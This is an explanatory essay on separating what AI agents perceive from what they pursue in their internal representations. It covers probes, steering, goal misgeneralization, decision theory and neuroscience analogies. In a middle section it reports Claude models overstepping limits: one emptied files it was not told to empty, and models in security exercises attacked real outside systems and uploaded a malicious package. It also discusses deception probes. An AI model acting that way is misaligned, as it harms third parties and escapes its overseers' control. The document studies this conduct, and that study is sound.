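# Telling what an AI agent perceives from what it pursues in its internal representations

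## What does it mean for a network to perceive something, and to pursue it?

An agent that finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese needs at least an internal record of where the cheese is and something that sends it there rather than to an empty corner. In a mouse, we call these perceiving and wanting. Many artificial agents run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of small multiplications and additions that no programmer set by hand, and nothing in them is labelled as perceiving or wanting. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have found signals that they call goals, values, rewards or preferences. These names can easily be wrong, because an agent usually has to perceive whatever it pursues, so a signal that changes with the cheese's position may only record that position.

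Picture two programs that play mice in the same maze, with the same cheese in the top right corner. The seeker runs to the cheese. The avoider keeps as far from it as the walls allow. The avoider has to register the cheese's position just as carefully as the seeker does, because it cannot keep its distance from a thing it has not located. Suppose both programs rate every possible move by one rule and take the move with the highest rating:

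rating = w × (steps to the cheese now − steps to the cheese after the move)

If w is +1, a step toward the cheese scores +1 and a step away scores −1, so the program seeks the cheese. If w is −1, the scores flip and the program avoids it. Everything else in the two programs can be identical, including the stored position of the cheese.

Suppose an investigator examines only the seeker and finds numbers that change whenever the cheese moves. She overwrites them with the coordinates of an empty corner, and the program goes to that corner. She has changed its record of where the cheese is, though this could easily be mistaken for changing its goal. The same edit to the avoider's record makes it run away from the corner. What each program does about cheese depends on w, which she didn't change. The same problem arises with real networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*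 (2023) describes channels, or groups of units, that track the goal's location in a network trained to reach cheese.

### Inside a trained agent

A neural network passes its input, such as an image of the maze or a stretch of text, through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations in Claude, the company's language model, as "long lists of numbers" that come between the words going in and the words coming out.

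A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, meaningful properties that a network encodes as directions in the space of its activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network, to rebuild the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet from a few parts at a time:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

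Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of its features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

Game-playing agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. The policy, here a network, turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. The reward is a score, say 10 points for touching the cheese, and training adjusts the network's weights so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. After training, the policy can run without the reward, and it may pursue something other than what earned the points. In reinforcement learning, "value" means only the total future reward expected from a state under a given policy.

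Investigators mostly use probes, steering and activation patching to work out what activations stand for. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In an example from Friedman and Duede (2026), *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a language model processes "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". The probe receives the resulting activations, not the sentences themselves, with the label "true" for the first and "false" for the second. If it then labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in the examples, such as being widely believed by experts.

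Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see what they cause. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the activations for the tower until the answer "Paris" vanished, and then restored the original activations in one layer or another. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did much to bring back "Paris".

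### Perceptions, motives and forecasts

A perceptual representation is an internal state that tracks how things are, including where a goal object is. In both mice, this is the stored position of the cheese, top right. A motivational representation is an internal state that sets what the agent acts to bring about or avoid. In the toy programs, this is w. A forecast is an internal estimate of the chance of success or the reward that will follow. If the seeker's current route reaches the cheese seven times in ten, and the cheese is worth 10 points, the forecast reward is 7 points.

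A mismatch with the world is an error in a perceptual representation but not in a motivational one. If the record has the cheese at the top right and the cheese is at the bottom left, the record is wrong, and better eyesight would correct it. If the seeker aims to be at the cheese but is still at the entrance, nothing is in error, and the seeker still has to walk there. Friedman and Duede cite a similar mark of intentions from the philosophical literature, that an intention's function is to make the world match its content.

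An agent's forecast can change while its goal stays the same. If a door closes halfway along the corridor, the forecast can drop from 7 to 1 even though the cheese has not moved and the agent is just as set on reaching it. A spectator with a bet on the race could make the same forecast without caring about the cheese. Forecasts are easy to mistake for goals because they rise as the agent approaches what it is pursuing.

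A thermostat, one of Chalmers's examples, might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. Both numbers are temperatures inside one device, so it is hard to tell from the values alone which is the reading and which is the target. The heating comes on whenever the reading is below the target, so with a target of 70 it stays off in a room at 75. An engineer can switch it on by forcing the reading down to 65 or by raising the target to 80, and the boiler responds the same way at first. To tell the reading from the target, she has to find out what determines each number and what would happen next. If she raises the target, the heating stops once the room reaches 80, but if she holds the reading at 65, it never stops.

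Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A search of activations could therefore miss a standing attitude. A mouse that has only ever sought cheese might have no activation that changes with how much it wants cheese, just as w never changes while the toy program runs. It is also unclear whether a network must store what it perceives separately from what it pursues.

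### From active concepts to attitudes

Philosophers call believing and wanting propositional attitudes, meaning stances toward a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has learned that she is going to tonight's party. Anyone who knows both facts can guess that he will stay away. If he wanted to see her, the same belief would lead him to go.

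Chalmers argues that interpretability research has concentrated on concepts and needs to study attitudes too. He notes that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell which proposition a system represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough to identify the attitude either. A system that represents a war breaking out may believe that it has happened, assign it a probability, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. A list of active concepts would look much the same in all these cases.

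He would instead like a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. His short example for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of moving the queen to f8. A detector for that queen move would fire on both of the last two lines, because the move appears first in a judgement and then as a goal.

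Goals seem harder to read from a network's activations than beliefs. Chalmers sorts theories of what an internal state represents by two principles. Under the information principle, content depends on what the state correlates with upstream; under the use principle, it depends on what the state goes on to cause. Probing relies on the information principle, and it can work well for belief-like states. In one experiment he discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the tiles from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black tile into those for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend this to goals without independent information about what the goals are. In the maze, an experimenter can label thousands of images with the cheese's position because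 she put the cheese there, but she could label them with the agent's goal only if she already knew what the probe was meant to find.

The use principle covers desire. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Because this definition refers to beliefs, we can apply it to an agent only if we already know or assume something about what the agent believes.

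One objection is that programs have no minds and so have no attitudes of any kind. Chalmers avoids it by counting any state that plays the right role as an attitude, including a thermostat's, and the definitions above need nothing more. Friedman and Duede raise a more difficult objection. They doubt that probes can separate even believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for now. A hiker may plan around a bridge being closed without believing that it is. Researchers can tell the two states apart only by varying the evidence and the practical stakes and watching what changes, which training a probe on true and false sentences does not do. Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability has to rest on behaviour observed across many settings. Chalmers's distinction survives this objection, but if current probes can't separate two such similar states,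 they may also struggle to separate belief from desire cleanly.

### Knowing human values and holding them

An old dispute about AI risk involves the difference between representing something and being motivated by it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents part of this dispute as an imagined exchange. One side argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long been pessimistic about AI, should change their minds because language models picked up common sense quite easily and mostly do what people intend. The MIRI side replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care, not getting it to understand, and uses the slogan "The genie knows but doesn't care". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, made the same distinction in a 2024 note added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of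 Wishes*. He wrote that the essay is about what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, and that he never held that such a system would struggle to understand or predict human values.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a model can know what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean without being motivated by either, but it gives some weight to how early models learn these concepts, from human text at the start of training. This early learning may turn out to matter, but it doesn't help someone using a probe to tell whether a model is motivated by honesty, because an honesty feature should appear both in a model that is committed to honesty and in one that only knows what the word means.

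The same gap causes problems in monitoring when a detector for a concept fires and someone reads that as intent. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of a feature that separates true statements from false ones whether or not the model produced them. Such a feature might do well on a test of lie detection without tracking the model's aims.

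*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two deception probes for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that call for harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor rehearsing a line about a grandmother's urgent surgery. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these as deceptive. The rate stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line, so false content cannot fully explain the flags, and role-play framing is probably part of the cause. *Position* limits this finding to the two probes it tested. The newer probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) perform much better at the narrower task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false, but they are explicitly not meant to detect deceptive intent.

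A representation of wrongdoing may also fail to prevent the act. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a user asked an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to delete some files but forgot to supply the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. As it did so, an internal representation labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. This activation is consistent with two explanations. The model may only have recognised the act as the sort of thing people feel guilty about, or it may have had some inclination against the act that the task outweighed.

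The question of whether a model acted from belief or motive arose in 2026 after Claude models did real damage. During security exercises, models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems. In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked because it believed the targets were simulated. If so, the fault was a false belief, and the fix would be better information and a properly sealed test environment. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

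Its most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Investigators re-ran the model from points in the record with the evidence edited. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that separate copies of the model, shown the evidence piece by piece, took 79% of it as signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had taken 1% of it that way. That gap looks more like the result of the model's pursuit of the task distorting how it read the evidence than of a plain mistake about the facts. Belief still affected what the model did, though, since unambiguous evidence stopped it. The company's interpretability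 analyses, the only evidence taken directly from activations, "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

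## Why can behaviour alone not show what an agent believes and what it wants?

A mouse comes to a fork in a maze. There is cheese at the end of one branch, and the mouse has time to search only one. Its choice depends on p, the probability it gives to the cheese being on the left, and on how much it wants the piece it would find on each side. Decision theorists call the strength of a want its utility, written u. The mouse goes left when

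p × u(left) > (1 − p) × u(right)

One mouse is fairly sure the piece is on the left (p = 0.8), but assigns a utility of only 1 to a left-hand piece and 2 to a right-hand one. The two sides of the inequality are 0.8 and 0.4, so it goes left. Another mouse thinks the two branches are equally likely (p = 0.5) and assigns utilities of 4 and 2. Its two sides are 2 and 1, so it also goes left. For both mice, the expected utility of going left is twice that of going right.

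If utility grows in proportion to the amount of cheese, an experimenter can't tell the two mice apart by changing the portions, because both mice switch sides at the same point however she does it. Halving the left-hand portion makes both indifferent, and cutting it further sends both to the right.

Swapping the two pieces works better if the mice care about the pieces themselves. The first mouse then compares 0.8 × 2 with 0.2 × 1 and still goes left, while the second compares 0.5 × 2 with 0.5 × 4 and turns right. But if the utilities depend on the places, perhaps because one end of the maze is darker, neither mouse changes direction after the swap.

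The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent's preferences determine a single set of probabilities if they meet certain conditions. One condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, is that an outcome must be equally good whatever the state of the world in which it occurs. Another is that the agent must have preferences over every pairing of states with outcomes, including absurd ones, such as drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. An observer who accepts these conditions can infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, but only by first assuming something about its desires.

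### Trading probability against desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory drops Savage's division between states and outcomes. Every event, including the agent's own acts, has a probability P and a desirability V, and the same preferences can then fit different combinations of the two. *Probability is real and value is complex*, an online essay, shows why with a diagram. Each event is an arrow that runs P units across and P × V units up, so its slope is V and steeper arrows are better. Rotating the whole diagram gives every arrow a new probability and a new desirability. As long as all the arrows still point rightward, their order of steepness stays the same, and so do the agent's preferences. The essay calls this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

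In the essay's example, an agent has to take a left or a right path and does not know whether it is in Left World or Right World. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandit country. In Right World the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. If the agent starts out thinking all four combinations equally likely, a turn of 30 degrees gives these figures:

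| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Left World if it goes left | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of Left World if it goes right | 50% | 69% |
| Desirability of the city | 1 | 3.73 |
| Desirability of bandit country | −1 | −0.27 |
| Desirability of the swamp | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| Desirability of the village | 0.5 | 1.51 |
| Overall desirability of going left | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Overall desirability of going right | −0.25 | 0.29 |

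After the turn, the agent is much less confident that it will find the city on the left, but it wants to get there much more, and it still goes left.

The new beliefs are odd because they treat the agent's choice of path as evidence about which world it is in. Readers of the essay objected to this, and Savage's theory rules it out by keeping the state of the world separate from the act. The rotation must also stop short of 45 degrees, where the arrow for the city would point straight up, with a probability of zero. According to *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a single set of probabilities returns if desirability is unbounded or if the agent directly judges which events are more likely. Those judgements would be evidence beyond the agent's choices.

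### Any goal can fit any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well given what it believes and wants. Without that assumption, behaviour reveals much less. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent's policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function here is what the agent pursues, which may differ from the score it received in training. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains everything else about the agent, including its skill, biases and false beliefs.

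Even if an observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with any policy. This is because the agent's planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

The cheese-seeking program described earlier could therefore have no goal, only a planner with fixed moves. It could instead have a reward function that gives 1 to whichever move it makes and 0 to the rest. Or it could have the goal of avoiding cheese and a planner that always picks the worst move for that goal. In the toy rule, this means changing w from +1 to −1 and taking the move with the lowest rating instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel out, so the program still runs to the cheese.

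Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to that length, so simplicity cannot separate a goal from its opposite. Explanations with no real goal are about as short as any explanation can be, since every candidate must contain enough information to produce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human would be longer, because it would have to specify the strength of each bias.

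These results assume a reasonable programming language and put no limits on the planner. People avoid this problem every day because they share ideas about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For an artificial agent, evidence from inside the network might also limit the possible planners. Hardly anyone would seriously propose the perfectly incompetent cheese-avoider, so in practice the harder cases are those where two sensible goals fit the same behaviour.

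### When training rewards two goals equally

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up several such cases. In CoinRun, a platform game, they trained an agent on levels where a coin worth 10 points always lay at the right end, so going right earned the same score as going for the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Similarly, a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

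Despite its name, "goal misgeneralization" may come from a mistaken belief or faulty perception rather than a wrong goal, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which. A mouse that runs to an empty corner may want to be in the corner, or it may want cheese and assume that cheese is always there. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent like theirs "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Better perception would fix that failure, but it wouldn't help an agent that just wants to go to the right.

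Reaching the coin is also weak evidence of what an agent wants. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent with standard training got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

More varied training can separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to go after coins anywhere.

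Changing the environment after training can also rule out explanations. The original CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". Such a test can only decide between explanations that someone has already thought of. Their formal method for inferring goals has the same limit. When they tried it on a simple grid, they used one candidate goal, "reach this square", for each accessible square. The candidates did not include "reach the cheese, which I wrongly believe is on this square".

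### Measuring which features an agent pursues

Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach a red, blue or black object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching it earned 1 point and every other step lost 0.1. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 more went through a further stage of training with a red or black goal. Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, if either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

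They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The chance that an agent picks object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

so an object 400 points ahead should win about ten times in eleven. To measure how strongly an agent pursues a feature, they average the scores of all the objects that have it, for example all crosses of any colour. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

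Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Preferences from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For instance, after training on a red cross, an agent that already pursued red objects favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

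Brown and Young describe these patterns as values, but the scores also depend on what the agents can see. The maze walls were black, so a low score for black could mean that agents don't care about it or that they have trouble picking it out. An agent that trained on a red cross and heads for a blue one may like crosses in general, or it may hardly register the difference in colour. The scores predict well where an agent will go, and Brown and Young predict the scores fairly well from training history alone, but the scores do not separate what an agent perceives from what it pursues. The study also used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

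### Would the agent still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more targeted intervention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed either way. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. In terms of expected utility, the condition is

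utility of what the agent does ≤ utility of an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

The guaranteed set of outcomes must also contain nothing unnecessary, which keeps side effects like the car out of it.

An experimenter can rarely see an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent picks the best policy under every possible intervention, changes policy only when it gains by doing so, and has the same causal model as the experimenter.

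They apply this to the CoinRun agents. When a coin was placed directly in front of the agent with standard training, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it went there. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end, and they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple".

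The test can identify the outcome an agent acts for, but it doesn't separate belief from desire. Both mice at the fork would stop running if someone handed them the cheese, so the test wouldn't reveal their different probabilities and utilities. It also works only if the agent notices that the outcome is guaranteed. A mouse that fails to recognise the cheese at its feet will run to the corner even if cheese is all it wants. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin may likewise have wanted the coin but failed to recognise it.

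A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Interventions are still useful, because an experimenter can test many of these descriptions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. But she can always describe the goal in finer detail than her experiments have tested.

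Ward and colleagues found a case where their own test for intention gives an unclear answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, since it changed its behaviour once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both consistent with the translation and the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case its beliefs changed. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case its goals changed.

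## Which tests separate a perceived thing from a pursued one?

Investigators who can inspect a network's internal representations have more evidence than its choices alone, but neither a successful probe nor a successful edit is enough to show that they have found its goal.

### When a probe works

A probe for the cheese's position should work equally well on a mouse that seeks the cheese and one that avoids it, since both need that position. A perfect score would show that a mouse registers the cheese, but not whether the mouse will run toward it or away.

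A high score may not show even that much, since a probe can also learn things for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, deal with this by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. If the real task is to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

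selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe has low selectivity, researchers cannot tell whether it relied on the property they care about or on spurious features.

The correction can be large. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. But random labels may be an unfair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, which is not what the real task requires.

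A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by picking up only a state's position in the reasoning. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original probes beat these by an average of 0.284 when the model was Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the average gap was 0.263.

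The same control would work in the maze. The investigator would collect activations from seekers and avoiders with the cheese in the same corner, shuffle the "seeker" and "avoider" labels, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe did better, it would have to be using something other than the cheese's position. It could still be using the mouse's next step, because seekers and avoiders also move in different directions.

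### Neurons that seemed to encode value

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with action values, the rewards that an animal expects from each of its available actions. These are forecasts rather than wants, but the same error could affect a search for either. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses again and again between two options whose chances of reward change from time to time. Researchers estimate its action values from its past choices and rewards, using an update such as

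new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

so a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. If a neuron's firing follows the value of exactly one option, it counts as an action-value neuron. Several studies found many of these neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) tested the method on simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unrelated to the task. It classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same share as for simulated neurons that actually encoded action values. It also misclassified real neurons recorded in unrelated experiments, including 36% of those from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the length of the experiment did not solve the problem. The errors arise because firing rates and action values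 both change slowly, and two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by chance.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest comparing each neuron's firing with the action values from other sessions as well as its own, and counting the neuron only if the values from its own session fit unusually well. In recordings from rats' basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, this cut the share of neurons counted as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

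They also found a problem unrelated to slow drift. They simulated an animal that learned which option to prefer without ever estimating the value of either. Of the neurons that encoded its probability of choosing an option, 38% were misclassified as action-value neurons. The animal's preference depended on both options, but in a noisy recording the link to one of them often fell just short of statistical significance, so the neuron seemed to follow only the other.

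Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings with four stricter tests. With three of the tests, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in seven of the eight rat brain areas they examined. With the fourth, a comparison between sessions, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum. The fourth test may be too strict, because rewards changed in similar patterns from one session to the next. Action-value signals therefore probably exist, but many of the neurons also carried information about the animal's likely choice or the total value on offer.

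An artificial agent's activations also change gradually as it crosses a maze, so an investigator who treats every frame as independent evidence could make the same mistake. She could use the same remedy and check whether a signal fits its own episode better than it fits other episodes.

### When an edit works

Editing a signal can show that it affects behaviour, which a probe cannot do. A very small network shows how much this leaves open. It has two internal numbers. The first, c, is +1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second, h, is +1 if the mouse seeks cheese and −1 if it avoids it. The mouse goes left with probability

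P(left) = sigmoid(2ch), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. For a seeker with cheese on the left, 2ch is 2, and the mouse goes left with probability 0.88. With the cheese on the right, 2ch is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The investigator can now edit either number in a seeker:

| Position of the cheese | P(left), no edit | P(left), c set to −1 | P(left), h set to −1 |
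|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With the cheese on the left, both edits have the same effect, so from this layout alone she could not tell whether she had changed the network's record of where the cheese is or made the mouse avoid the cheese. With the cheese on the right, setting c to −1 changes nothing, because c is already −1, but setting h to −1 sends the mouse left, away from the cheese.

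The kind of edit also matters. If she flips signs instead of setting fixed values, flipping c has the same effect as flipping h in every layout, because (−c) × h = c × (−h). Steering, which adds a fixed amount, does separate them. With the cheese on the right, adding −2 to c gives −3 and lowers the probability of going left to 0.002, while adding −2 to h raises it to 0.88.

Now suppose the layer she edits holds only the product ch. A product of +1 could come from a seeker with cheese on the left or an avoider with cheese on the right. Setting it to −1 sends the mouse right in both cases, and no edit to this layer can change only the recorded position or only the goal. An earlier layer might still hold the two numbers separately. If she trained a position probe on this layer using only seekers, it would work perfectly on them, because for them ch equals c, but it would be wrong every time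 on avoiders.

### Changing how much the agent wants something

In a devaluation test, the investigator changes how much an agent wants an outcome without changing the scene, and checks which signals change. Feeding the toy mouse until it no longer cares about cheese would lower h from 1 to 0. The mouse would then go left half the time, ch would drop to 0, and c would stay the same.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this in reverse by making rats want something that had disgusted them. Whenever one metal lever appeared, along with a sound, a tube squirted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

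The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day, the rats were shown the levers without any liquid. They went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They had not tasted the salt solution since the injections, so they could not have learned that they now liked it. The sugar lever was as attractive as before and the rats still ignored the third lever, which means the drugs had not just made them more active or fonder of levers in general. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost part of its appeal.

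The rats saw the same lever on both days, and nothing had changed what they expected to follow it. Only their need for salt was different. The experiment therefore separates wanting from perception in behaviour. To look for the difference in the brain, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after strong activity, in other rats. Fos rose most, by 1,700%, in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in rats that both lacked salt and saw the salt lever. Lack of salt alone produced smaller rises in fewer areas. Activity that is strongest when the cue and the need coincide is more like ch than h. A devaluation test can find signals that depend on wanting, but it doesn't show that they depend on wanting alone.

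Many artificial agents have no equivalent of a salt appetite. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an online essay, argues that an agent that learns about reward only from rewards it has already received would keep avoiding the lever, because every past encounter with it was bad. The essay's author has since withdrawn it as containing many mistakes, but this point agrees with Robinson and Berridge.

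An investigator could give an agent an appetite for cheese by training it with a light that is green when cheese earns points and red when it doesn't. But the agent also sees the light, so a signal that changes with the light may only record its colour. She could use a light in some mazes and a tone in others during training, then look for a signal that responds the same way to both. Even that signal might only record, in general, whether cheese currently earns points, which an agent could do without pursuing points. She would still need to edit the signal and see whether the agent stopped seeking cheese.

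### Keeping the same meaning across scenes

A motivational signal should have the same relation to what the agent pursues in every scene. In the toy network, h stays at +1 in a seeker wherever the cheese is, while c and ch change when the cheese moves. Only h passes both this test and the devaluation test, because feeding the mouse changes h and ch but not c.

Neuroscientists needed such a test for the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain region involved in attention and eye movements. Its neurons fire more when a monkey can earn a larger reward by looking at a certain place, and many researchers concluded that they encode the value of looking there. *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* (Leathers, 2015) describes John Maunsell's 2004 warning that these signals might reflect attention instead. Experiments that vary only rewards cannot settle this, because larger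 rewards also draw more of the monkey's attention.

Leathers and his supervisor Carl Olson added penalties. Two monkeys chose between pictures on the left and right of a screen by looking toward one. Some pictures signaled a large or small amount of water, and others signaled that the monkey would have to stare at a picture for a long or short time, up to 8 seconds for one monkey and 3.2 seconds for the other. A neuron that encodes value should fire more for a larger reward and less for a larger penalty, while one that encodes salience, meaning how much something matters for good or ill, should fire more for both. Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study illustrates salience with a $20 bill and a snake, which both attract attention.

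The 67 LIP neurons fired 21% more for a picture that signaled a large reward than for one that signaled a small reward, and 31% more for a picture that signaled a large penalty than for one that signaled a small penalty. When both pictures signaled rewards, the neurons fired more for the picture the monkeys chose. But when both signaled penalties, the monkeys nearly always chose the smaller penalty, so the neurons fired more for the picture the monkeys rejected. An investigator who had tested only rewards could have mistaken the firing for a signal of what the monkeys wanted.

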